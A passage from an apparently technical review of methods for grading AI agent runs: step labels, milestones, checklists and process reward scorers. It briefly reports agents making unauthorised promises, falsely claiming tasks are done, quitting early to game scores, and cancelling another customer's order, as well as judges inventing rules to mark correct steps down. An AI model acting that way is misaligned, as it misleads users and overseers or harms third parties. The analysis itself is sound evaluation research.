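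Gemini-3-Flash gave every step +1, so it matched seven of the eight labels but missed the only error. GPT-5.2 caught the error but also marked down the last three steps, partly because it judged the transfer unnecessary. It matched only five labels, yet got full marks for finding the first error. In this example, GPT-5.2 would be better for a developer who wants to stop an agent before it makes an unauthorised promise, but a developer using it to reward good steps in training would fail to reward three of them.

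Reasoning before answering generally improved accuracy. It raised Gemini-3-Flash's step accuracy by about three points and its first-error accuracy by nearly 11. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose chat version beat the thinking version on BFCL and τ²-bench. Fan and colleagues suggest that training for dialogue explains this result, but they didn't test it.

Small judges lost the most accuracy on harder tasks. From HotpotQA to the harder GAIA, step accuracy fell by 22.8 points for Qwen3-4B and by 2.9 for the non-thinking Gemini-3-Flash. On the longest quarter of runs in each benchmark, step accuracy dropped by about 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by about 11 to 22. In HotpotQA and GAIA runs, the first error was often in the first step, for example a malformed tool call. In τ²-bench runs it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request, so a judge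 had to follow a long and mostly correct conversation to find it.

### Too many positives, and the trouble with neutral steps

Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of the best proprietary judge family, Gemini-3-Flash, and the best open one, Qwen3-30B. Both gave +1 too often, Qwen3-30B more so. Based on the judges' explanations, they report that this happens when a judge misses a small factual error or policy violation in a long text, or doesn't detect that the agent is repeating a failed action. Judges also sometimes mark down a correct step for breaking a rule that doesn't exist.

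The bias towards +1 matters more for training than one would expect from the accuracy figures. If a developer uses the labels as rewards, each wrong +1 reinforces a mistake. The agent will then take more of the steps that the judge wrongly approves, so the judge's errors may become more common than they were in the test.

Neutral steps were the hardest for both judges, which usually mislabeled them as good. A search that finds nothing might be acceptable exploration (0), a pointless repeat (−1) or a necessary part of ruling things out (+1), and its text may be identical in all three cases. Fan and colleagues explain that the usefulness of such a step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses the result.

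That explanation is hard to reconcile with their instructions, which tell judges to grade each step only on the information available at the time. A judge that follows them can't use the later evidence, yet the criteria for 0 and +1 both refer to the step's effect on progress.

Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge that got all of them wrong could still have a step accuracy of about 95%. Measuring how well a judge detects wasted steps therefore requires separate results for the neutral category. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) avoids the category by pairing a correct action with a plausible wrong one and testing which a model chooses.

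### How a weak agent can have a good share of correct steps

Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five agents, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to abandon difficult tasks early, before making more errors.

The error-propagation rule strengthens this effect. Suppose two agents each take two correct steps, then make the same mistake, never correct it, and fail the user. One stops right after the mistake, so two of its three steps are correct, or 67%. The other continues for five more steps based on the false assumption, so only two of its eight steps are correct, or 25%.

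The share of correct steps can even favour a failed run over a successful one. By the labels in the table above, the run that finishes too early on order 4471 has two correct steps out of three (67%), while the run that finishes too late has four out of seven (57%). The customer would prefer the late run. Counting correct steps ranks these two runs correctly, but it ties the late run with the complete one and generally favours longer runs. Ranking agents by either number also requires the success rate.

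### Choosing the best of eight runs

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help with best-of-N selection. For each GAIA task they had eight complete runs, and a judge had to pick one. They compared four rules:

- Outcome: take the first run that the judge predicts to be successful.
- Count: take the run with the most +1 steps.
- Share: take the run with the highest proportion of +1 steps.
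- Two-stage: keep the runs that the judge predicts to be successful, then choose among them by their step labels.

They report the results as percentages and don't state the number of tasks, but every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 53. The easiest level of GAIA's validation set also has 53 tasks, according to *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on agents that reuse past experience, so these were probably the tasks used. The results below are the number of tasks solved out of 53.

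| Judge | Outcome | Count | Share | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 19 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 30 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 30 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

Majority voting, which picks the most common answer among the eight runs without a judge, solved 26 tasks. A perfect judge would have solved 41, the number of tasks on which at least one run was right.

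The two-stage rule beat the outcome rule with all five judges, by 3, 8, 1, 4 and 1 tasks. This is some evidence that step labels add information, but it is weaker than five separate successes would be, because all the judges worked on the same tasks. The largest gain was for a judge whose outcome predictions had done worse than majority voting. With the two-stage rule, that judge beat majority voting by one task.

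The two-stage rule gave the best result, 34 of 53 tasks (64.2%), compared with 30 for the same judge using the outcome rule. That difference could be due to chance. Even in the case most favourable to the two-stage rule, where it solved every task the outcome rule solved and four more, two equally good rules would produce a 4–0 split in either direction one time in eight. Each task accounts for 1.9 percentage points, and most of the gaps in the table are three tasks or fewer.

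The same caution applies to the test of the error-propagation rule. Removing the rule lowered the best score from 64.2% to 50.9% (34 tasks to 27), but raised another judge's score from 49.1% to 52.8% (26 tasks to 28). A loss of seven tasks is hard to dismiss, but because one score fell and the other rose, the test doesn't settle whether the rule helps selection in general. The rule may still be useful for its original purpose of making human labels less ambiguous.

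### Correct steps and causes of success

The human labels show that trained people can apply a shared standard to an agent's steps and mostly agree, so a developer can measure whether a judge follows that standard. Models can also learn the standard. In a training test, Fan and colleagues raised accuracy from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Even when annotators agree on a standard, their labels don't show whether a step caused the run to succeed or fail. In the complete run on order 4471, nearly any annotator would give +1 to the first lookup, which finds the order and shows that it is open. But `get_shipment` and `cancel_order` both accept the order number that the customer supplied, so the agent could have skipped the lookup and still succeeded. Similarly, an agent might make a mistake in a run that would have failed anyway because the agent had no permission to cancel anything. To find out whether a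 step affected the outcome, someone would have to rerun the task from that step, with and without it, but the annotators only read the logs.

It can also be unclear which step caused a failure. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained small judges to write out their reasoning, label each step and predict whether the whole attempt had succeeded. They rewarded the judges only for predicting the outcome correctly. They expected this to improve both skills, because a judge has to check the steps to predict the outcome. Across the 20 judges in the earlier test, the two skills had a correlation of 0.81.

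The method worked very well in mathematics, raising one 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a written solution. On AgentProcessBench, the same model's first-error accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. All three judges tested on agent runs improved on average, but by no more than 5.4 points, and one got worse on HotpotQA.

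The paper's explanation is that a wrong answer in mathematics usually contains a wrong line, whereas an agent may fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored without making progress. In the early run on order 4471, for example, the agent never cancelled the order, so a judge can correctly predict that the run failed without finding fault with anything the agent did.

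Restarting the agent and counting successes doesn't replace human labels either, because, as the same paper points out, an agent can reach a right answer from a wrong step. Suppose the agent misreads "still in the warehouse" as "lost in transit" and so cancels order 4471. Every restart from the misreading might end with the order correctly cancelled, but a person would still mark the misreading as an error.

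## Measuring partial progress with milestones and checklists

Step labels show which actions were sound, but not how much of the task a failed run completed. If a customer asks for three changes, an agent that makes two and an agent that makes none both fail a pass-or-fail test. To tell these runs apart, a developer can list the states or events a successful run should reach, known as milestones or subgoals, and score each run by how many it reaches. The score depends on who writes the list, how a program recognises a match, and how much each item counts.

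### Subgoals in a fixed sequence

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentBoard*, a benchmark of about 1,000 tasks, including household chores, text games, web browsing and tool use. Many of the models the researchers tested almost never finished a task, so it was hard to tell from success rates which were better. The researchers therefore introduced a second measure, the progress rate.

For most task types, they wrote the subgoals by hand. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. A program searches the environment's replies for text showing that the agent has met each subgoal. All subgoals count equally, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. With K subgoals, the rule is

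progress at step t = highest value so far of (subgoals met / K)

Other tasks need no list because the program can compare the current state with the goal directly. For a spreadsheet, it measures the share of cells that match the finished sheet.

The progress rate separated models that had similar success rates. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b finished 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. The progress rate also agreed with human judgment. Four of the paper's authors rated 60 runs on each of eight task types without seeing the automatic scores, and their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with those scores on every type. Since the raters had also designed the measure, this agreement mainly shows that the program does what they intended.

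A high progress rate can hide an agent's failure to end a task. On database queries, CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0% against 52.5%) but finished only about half as many tasks (13.3% against 25.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to produce the finish action.

### Flexible order and forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) allows milestones to come in different orders and adds "minefields", events that must not happen. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios for an assistant with 34 tools, including some for contacts, messages and phone settings. One expert wrote the scenarios and milestones, and another tested them by playing the agent.

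In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent looks up the contact, before or after turning on the service.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right details, after both of those events.
4. The message database then contains a text to the right number with roughly the right wording.

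A program rates the similarity between each milestone and each turn from 0 to 1. It tries every way of matching milestones to turns that respects the required order, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message would score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The program combines the conditions within a milestone using a geometric mean, so one complete mismatch reduces that milestone's score to zero. For example, a text with the right wording sent to the wrong number scores zero on the fourth milestone.

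If a run matches a minefield even partly, its whole score becomes zero. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly where they have withheld a tool the agent needs. For example, an agent that can't look up the current time should not call `timestamp_diff`, because it would have to invent one of the two times.

Weak models did well on these impossible tasks for the wrong reason. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on them, while GPT-4o scored only 42.0. On tasks that required several tool calls, Mistral scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 80.1. Mistral often failed to call tools at all, which happened to be safe when the right tool was missing. Lu and colleagues describe its high score as a side effect. A high score on impossible tasks therefore means little unless the same agent also calls tools when the right ones are available.

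### Key steps from successful runs

Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones took many revisions and deep knowledge of the tools, which makes it hard to cover more tasks. *ProgRM* (2025), which deals with agents that operate an app by tapping and typing, extracts milestones from successful runs instead.

Because a task may have several good solutions, the method first groups similar successful runs at the same task. For each group, it makes a recipe from the runs' longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions they share in the same order, ignoring anything in between. It then compares any new run with the recipe that run completes most fully, and treats the matching actions as key steps.

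Progress at a key step is its position in the recipe divided by the number of actions in the recipe, so the third of five actions gets 0.6. Every other step keeps the value of the last key step before it. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict these values. During training, the agent's reward for each step is the increase in predicted progress, which has the form of potential-based shaping with progress as the potential.

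The experiments used 150 test tasks in the WikiHow app, whose test environment has built-in milestones. An agent trained with an outcome reward model completed 58.7% of the tasks. An agent trained with automatically extracted key steps completed 59.3%, one task more, and one trained with the built-in milestones completed 62.0%, five tasks more than the first. These results give little reason to think that the automatically extracted steps improved the agent, though the idea of rewarding progress may still be sound.

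The recipe-based model estimated progress more accurately than the outcome model, with an average error at key steps of 0.126 against 0.171. The version trained on built-in milestones had an error of 0.036, but the comparison favours it because the errors were measured against those same milestones. The recipe-based model sometimes gave a high score to an agent that had tapped thumbs-down when the user wanted thumbs-up.

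### Checklists with many items and one reward

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the criteria as a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn of an existing conversation between a user and an agent. This cost about $0.10 per conversation. Each item has a condition for passing, examples of failure, a weight, and a list of any items that must come first. The weights for a turn add up to 1.

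During training, a smaller judge model checks the list after every step. An item adds its weight to the reward once, when it changes from unmet to met and its prerequisites are already met. Zhang and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions because open-ended scores vary at random, and GRPO can magnify small random differences within a group.

Zhang and colleagues tested giving the resulting rewards to the whole run, to each turn of the conversation, or to each step. Step rewards produced the fastest learning at first, but training later collapsed. With rewards for the whole run, the agent learned more slowly but kept improving. The researchers attribute the collapse to noise from the judge and the simulated tools, which affects training more often when every step has its own reward.

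The final version therefore has many criteria but adds their results into one number per run. Every step in the run still gets the same advantage, as in plain GRPO, so the checklist doesn't show which steps deserve credit. But it can provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, as long as the attempts stop at different points.

Zhang and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way with one that learned to imitate the same conversations.

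| Benchmark | Imitation | Checklist rewards | The judge model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL, several rounds | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

The agent outperformed the model that had graded it on two of the three benchmarks. But the baseline was trained by imitation, not by reinforcement learning from a single pass-or-fail judgment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checklists from that of reinforcement learning in general.

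### Subgoals recovered from the run itself

A fixed list can miss progress on a route its author didn't foresee. To avoid this, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the subgoals from what the agent was trying to do. (GUI stands for graphical user interface, so these agents also work by clicking and typing.) A critic model reads the agent's explanations of its actions and divides the run into consecutive groups, each serving one subgoal, such as "Navigate to Chrome Settings".

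The critic then gives every action two labels. One records whether the action worked, and the other its contribution to the subgoal. A fixed table turns the pair into a score. For an action that fully worked, the scores are:

| Contribution | Score |
|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 |
| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 |
| Redundant | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 |

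A failed action scores 0 whatever its purpose, and the critic's instructions class a premature finish as failed. The critic uses the same table to score each group's contribution to the whole task, and revises those scores after it has seen every group. The reward for an action is

reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

A useful, efficient click thus earns 0.8 in a group that scores 1.0, but only 0.22 in a redundant group that scores 0.2.

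On a benchmark of key actions that people marked as good or bad, the method was right 81.2% of the time. GPT-5 with the better of two standard prompts reached 77.7%, and the critic's own model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached at most 70.8% with those prompts. Grouping by subgoal contributed to the gain, since accuracy fell to 75.4% when the critic treated the whole run as one group and to 73.4% when it used fixed windows of five screenshots.

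Finding every bad step was much harder. On a second benchmark, which labels all steps, the method caught 57.0% of the errors, but only 30.9% of the steps it flagged were errors. A developer who used it to stop agents would interrupt many good steps.

Shang and colleagues also used the scores in training, adding them to the usual advantage from the final outcome. On 140 office and browser tasks, the agent's average success rate over three evaluations was 34.5%, compared with 30.4% with outcome rewards alone. On the 65 tasks it had not trained on, the rates were 9.2% and 6.2%, a difference of about two tasks.

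Step scores didn't ruin training here as they did for Zhang and colleagues. The outcome reward may have prevented it, or 30 rounds of training may have been too few for the damage to appear. The critic may also have been less noisy than CM2's judge, since it used all 27 billion of its parameters at once, while the judge used only 3 billion of its 30 billion. No experiment separates these explanations.

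### One request, three runs

Suppose a customer writes, "Cancel order 4471, send order 4480 to my office, and email me the invoice for order 4390." The developer expects the agent to call `cancel_order`, `change_address` and `send_invoice`, in that order. Three agents respond as follows:

- The partial run cancels 4471, changes the address and finishes without sending the invoice.
- The unlisted route makes the first two changes with a general tool called `edit_order`, then sends the invoice. Everything ends up as the customer asked.
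- The harmful run completes all three parts but also cancels order 4417, which belongs to someone else.

The table applies simplified versions of the scoring rules to these runs.

| Scoring rule | Partial run | Unlisted route | Harmful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All final records must be right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress rate, matching the expected tools' replies | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| ToolSandbox milestones on the final records, with changes to other customers' orders forbidden | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
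| ProgRM label at the last step, with one recipe of the three expected calls | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| CM2 checklist on results, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Adaptive grouping has no row because it scores each action separately. If the critic judges correctly, the partial run gets high scores for its two changes and 0 for finishing. The unlisted route gets high scores throughout, and the harmful run gets 0 only for cancelling 4417.

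ProgRM gives the unlisted route a score of 1 partly by accident. Neither call to `edit_order` matches the recipe, so progress stays at 0 until the third and last action, `send_invoice`, raises it to 1. An agent that only sent the invoice would get the same score. This flaw matters less in an app, where an agent usually can't reach a late screen without passing through earlier ones.

Three of the five rules give the harmful run full marks because they only add credit for listed items. ToolSandbox's rule gives it zero, but only if the author thought to forbid the harmful action. The zero also puts the harmful run level with a run that did nothing and below the partial run. That ranking seems right for cancelling a stranger's order, but it would be too severe for a misspelled note on the customer's account.

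### Difficulties with partial scores

Ma and colleagues restricted some tasks that had several valid routes so that each had only one set of subgoals. For example, where an agent could boil a liquid on a stove or in a blast furnace, they told it which to use. They report that this affected under 5% of all tasks, but it affected 40% of those in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab. The restriction makes scoring consistent, but these tasks no longer test whether the agent can choose a route.

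Checking results rather than actions allows for many routes to the goal without restricting the task. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 to accept different operations that lead to the same verifiable result, though their sample checklist also asks whether the agent called a particular tool. An agent may also skip a listed item that it doesn't need, such as the first lookup on order 4471. *CirrusBench* (2026), a test based on cloud customer service, counts skipped subtasks separately and treats them as a sign of efficiency.

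**Subgoals of unequal weight.** ScienceWorld's original scoring gave some necessary subgoals as little as 1 point out of 100, so an agent could do a lot of work and still score close to zero. Ma and colleagues made the weights equal. Equal weights are simple but arbitrary, since in the task of freezing orange juice, opening the freezer counts as much as producing solid juice. CM2's weights can reflect importance, but they depend on GPT-5's estimate of it. In the example, the weights determine whether the partial run scores 0.8 or 0.67.

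Changing the weights cannot make a progress score measure value in the sense of expected success. If the agent in the partial run had no permission to send invoices, its progress would still be 0.67 but its chance of success would be zero.

Some measures still give an agent credit for progress that it later undoes. Suppose the agent cancels order 4471 and then reinstates it by mistake. AgentBoard's progress rate doesn't fall, because it records the highest value so far. A CM2 checklist item likewise keeps its reward once it has been given. ToolSandbox can match a milestone to the turn when the order was cancelled, regardless of what happens later, unless the test author adds a check on the final state or forbids the reversal. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) avoids the problem in one of its measures by measuring progress at the end of the conversation.

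Scoring only the latest state during a run can penalise a necessary step, because the agent sometimes has to undo something to move forward. If a block is in the right place but another one belongs underneath it, the agent must first move it away, which lowers the score. Using the highest score so far avoids this penalty.

ProgRM neither rewards nor penalizes steps outside its recipe, including unusual but necessary detours. If every successful run in a group includes such a detour, it should become part of the recipe. CM2's step-reward version spreads the credit for a checklist item back over every step taken after the item's prerequisites were met, so it rewards necessary detours but also any pointless steps in the same stretch.

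Shang and colleagues' critic can distinguish between the two because it judges each action's purpose. In a failed attempt to turn on a privacy setting in Chrome, the critic marked a click on the wrong page as exploratory and the click back as useful. It gave a score of 0 to the agent's premature claim that the task was done. Such judgments require knowledge of the software. Of 65 mistakes that Shang and colleagues examined, 41.5% came from a lack of knowledge about the right menu, setting or syntax.

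Some tasks have no value to the user until every part is done. The customer in the example benefits from two changes out of three, but a traveller who needs three connecting flights may be worse off with only two, having paid for tickets that don't reach the destination. A developer can treat the three bookings as conditions of one milestone, which scores zero if any flight is missing, or report success separately from progress. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* does the latter, with a setting that counts a run as successful only if it meets every subgoal.

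A looser cut-off can lead to partial progress being reported as success. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox run as successful when its score exceeds 0.55. Under that rule, the partial run and the traveller with two flights would both count as successes.

In training, the same leniency can teach an agent to stop early. ProgRM's rewards add up to the progress at the end of the run, so an agent that quits after two of three parts still earns about two thirds of the total. Potential-based rewards have the same problem if the potential isn't reset to zero when the run ends.

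## Experiments that choose the next action by its score

Milestones and checklists measure how far an agent has got. A developer can also use a score during the run, by having the agent propose several actions and take the one that scores highest. The developer can then test any scorer by keeping the agent the same, changing only the scorer, and counting how many tasks the agent completes.

### Searching over actions

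Suppose the agent has found order 4471 and proposes three next steps: `get_shipment(4471)`, `cancel_order(4471)` and `finish("Order 4471 has not shipped.")`. A scorer that predicts the chance of success might give them 0.95, 0.60 and 0.02. The simplest rule is to execute the highest-scoring action, here `get_shipment(4471)`, then propose and score new actions at the next step.

Beam search keeps several partial runs going. At each step, the agent proposes M actions for each of N partial runs, the scorer grades all N × M proposals, and the N with the highest scores continue. An 8×8 search grades up to 64 proposals per step. If the scorer slightly underrates a good action, that action may still be among the N that continue. As with best-of-N, each run needs its own copy of the environment. For example, order 4471 might be cancelled in one run's copy of the database and open in another's.

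A developer can also use best-of-N to choose among finished runs. All these methods use only the ranking of the scores, so a scorer can help for the wrong reason. For example, failed runs are longer than successful ones on HotpotQA, GAIA and τ²-bench, so a scorer that gave shorter runs higher scores would probably beat a random choice there. It would also give higher scores to agents that quit early. A good result in a selection experiment shows that the score helps that agent on those tasks, but not that it measures what makes a step good.

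### Predicted value and the change between steps

Xi and colleagues trained their scorer, AgentPRM, to predict the action value of each step. Its training loss adds the squared error in the predicted value and the squared error in the predicted change from the previous step, weighted equally in their experiments. If the predictions for two consecutive steps are both 0.1 too high, the predicted change is correct and only the value errors add to the loss. If the first is 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, the predicted change is off by 0.2, which adds to the loss as well.

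The training labels come from 16 complete runs per task, without restarting the agent partway through. The real outcome is the target for the last step. For an earlier step, the target starts from the scorer's own current prediction and adds the later changes in its predictions. With no discount on later rewards,

target = current prediction + 0.95 × next change + 0.95² × the change after that + …

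Suppose a three-step run succeeds, and the scorer currently predicts 0.5 for the first step and 0.6 for the second. If the last step is given a value of 1 for the success, the targets for the three steps are 0.96, 0.98 and 1, so the earlier steps also get credit. This method is called temporal-difference estimation, and it learns from the differences between successive predictions.

Xi and colleagues compared this with restarting the agent 16 times after every step. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the restarts used 1.9 times as many tokens and produced a slightly worse scorer (70.5% success in 8×8 search, against 76.0%). But the restart method they tested labels a step 1 if at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds, and 0 otherwise, so a step with a 20% chance of success would get a 1 about 97% of the time. A very strong prover has the same weakness, because it succeeds from nearly any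 step. Using the share of successful restarts as the label might have narrowed the gap.

The main experiments used two small Qwen2.5 models as agents. Besides WebShop, the tasks were BabyAI, in which the agent follows instructions in a grid world, and TextCraft, in which it crafts items from Minecraft recipes. The table shows success rates for WebShop and TextCraft and average reward for BabyAI, all with 8×8 search.

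| Task and agent size | Outcome-only scorer | Value-only scorer | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 3 billion parameters | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| TextCraft, 3 billion | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| BabyAI, 3 billion | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| WebShop, 0.5 billion | 8.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| TextCraft, 0.5 billion | 27.8 | 26.8 | 32.9 |
| BabyAI, 0.5 billion | 78.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 |

The strongest result is the larger agent's on WebShop, where a 19-point gap across 100 queries is unlikely to be due to chance. On BabyAI, with 90 queries, the larger agent's gain over the value-only scorer amounted to less than one task. The smaller agent did slightly worse with AgentPRM than with the value-only scorer in a narrow 2×2 search (82.9 against 84.6). On TextCraft, the smaller agent scored 32.9%, no better than the same model did without search after training on its own successful runs.

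With the outcome-only scorer, more search could lower the success rate. The smaller agent's rate on WebShop fell from 19.5% with 2×2 search to 8.0% with 8×8 search. Xi and colleagues suggest that a wider search finds more actions that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Beam search also requires an outcome-only scorer to grade unfinished runs, even though it learns from finished ones.

The value-only scorer labels every step with the run's final reward, so it differs from AgentPRM in both its labels and its loss. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the second loss term. In a separate test, removing only that term made the results worse in both beam search and best-of-N.

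### Choosing between a right action and a plausible wrong one

*ToolPRMBench* tests scorers without running an agent. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history of a run, descriptions of the tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. The scorer has to pick the correct action. The cases come from four existing benchmarks, including BFCL and ToolSandbox.

The developers made the pairs in two ways. The first method isolates single mistakes. A model follows a reference run up to some step and then proposes its own next action, which becomes the wrong half of the pair if it uses a different tool or different key arguments. The second method captures the kinds of situation that agents get into. A model works freely until it fails the task, and then a second model compares the run with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a correct replacement.

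Either method can mislabel an action, because a reference run is rarely the only good solution. GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku therefore voted on whether the supposedly correct action in each pair was strictly better than the other. In a check of 100 approved pairs, people agreed with 96 of the labels.

The benchmark covers 17 scorers, including three that its developers trained from Qwen3-4B. ToolPRM-Base learned to name the better action, ToolPRM-CoT learned to write out reasons first, and ToolPRM-GRPO also went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. Their training pairs came only from BFCL and ToolSandbox. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the scorers. Random guessing would get 50%.

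| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Math-Shepherd (for mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
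| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Training by imitation lowered scores on new tools. On GTA and ToolTalk, for which none of the three ToolPRM models had training pairs, the original Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9%. ToolPRM-Base fell to 51.6% and ToolPRM-CoT to 56.0%, relative losses of 20.4% and 13.6%. ToolPRM-GRPO rose to 79.0%, a relative gain of 21.8%.

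ToolPRM-GRPO also has the highest average of all 17 scorers, but only because of its BFCL score. On the other three sets it averages 76.0%, while the three commercial models average between 84% and 85%.

The developers then used various scorers to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. More accurate scorers brought larger gains, and scorers with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without them. Suppose there are only two candidates, and looking up the shipment leads to success 95% of the time while guessing leads to success 60% of the time. A random choice between them succeeds 77.5% of the time. A scorer that picks the better action 44% of the time lowers that to about 75%, while one that picks it 86% of the time raises it to about 90%.

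### Why strong models score below chance on BFCL

Fourteen of the 17 scorers fell below 50% on BFCL, including all three commercial models, which got between 70% and 93% on the other sets. The BFCL test split has 111 pairs, so chance could explain GPT-5's 44.1% taken alone, but not Qwen3-4B's 30.1%. Many models seem to usually give the higher score to the action labelled wrong.

This is odd because GPT-5, Claude-4.5-haiku and a newer Gemini model than the one in the table helped to approve those labels. A model that approved most of the pairs should usually choose the approved action when given the same pairs again. But in the vote, a model judged whether one particular action was better than the other, whereas in the test it had to choose between two actions identified only by number. Models may agree with a suggested answer more readily than they would find it themselves. Repeating the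 vote with the test's wording would show whether this explains the gap.

Wrong labels probably aren't the whole explanation. About 36% of the pairs come from BFCL, so a representative sample of 100 would include about 36 BFCL pairs. Even if all four labels that people rejected were from BFCL, people would have accepted about 32 of the 36.

One of the BFCL pairs suggests another reason. A user asks the agent to copy some files into a folder called `backup_tests`. The wrong action calls `cp` with the files' paths, which would work on most computers. But BFCL's version of `cp` works only within the current folder, so the correct action is to change folders first. A scorer that relies on how `cp` usually behaves will get this wrong, even when it is given the tool's description.

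ToolPRM-GRPO scored 86.4% after training on BFCL pairs. It may have learned rules that apply to the BFCL tools, which would help an agent that uses them. It may also have learned to recognise a writing style, because the annotating model wrote the correct action in the pairs from failed runs, while the agent wrote the wrong one. The accuracy figure can't distinguish between these possibilities. ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-CoT trained on the same pairs but scored only 47.7% and 57.7%, so imitation was not enough to learn the pattern ToolPRM-GRPO found.

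The best-of-eight test offers some support for the labels, because higher accuracy went with larger gains on BFCL too. But that test counts success by BFCL's rules, and the developers used the same rules to decide which runs were failures when they made the pairs.

### A score that post-training leaves behind

Training a separate scorer may be unnecessary. Oh and colleagues use the result described earlier, that the logarithm of the ratio between a model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning is proportional to an advantage. They call this score *progress advantage* and compute it by feeding the run to both the final model and its base version, then recording the probability each assigns to every token of the agent's actions.

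The comparison with the base version matters because the final model's probabilities can be misleading on their own. In one airline run, where the agent correctly refuses to cancel a reservation, the final model assigns low probabilities to the agent's correct tool calls, perhaps because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose. The base version assigns them even lower probabilities, so the ratio is positive.

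Oh and colleagues generated eight runs per task and kept the one with the best score. In the table below, the AgentDojo tasks cover office work, banking and travel, and the airline tasks come from τ²-bench. "Single run" means one run in which the model always writes its most likely next token. "Perfect choice" is the share of tasks on which at least one of the eight runs succeeded.

| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B: single run | Selected run | Perfect choice | Qwen3.5-9B: single run | Selected run | Perfect choice |
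|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 19.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop | 32.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 48.5 | 43.3 | 48.5 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 54.6 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

All of the improvement came from WebShop and the airline tasks. On AgentDojo, even a perfect choice among the eight would only have matched the single run, so choosing by score could lower the result there but not raise it. On average, progress advantage beat three specially trained scorers, the best of which reached 33.6% and 54.9%, though none of the three had been trained on these benchmarks. Oh and colleagues also report that progress advantage beat their own reproduction of AgentPRM on WebShop.

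The results depend on the rule for combining token scores into a score for the run. For each task, Oh and colleagues picked the rule that worked best, which makes the results look better than a developer could expect on a new task. They report that a single fixed rule still outperformed the alternatives.

Progress advantage was also compared with a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at predicting whether a run had succeeded. The measure was the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one. Progress advantage did better for three of four agents on the airline tasks, while the judge did better for three of four on the retail tasks, by a wide margin (0.85 to 0.90 against 0.68 to 0.72). The airline results are less certain because that set has only 50 tasks and one agent completed just six of them.

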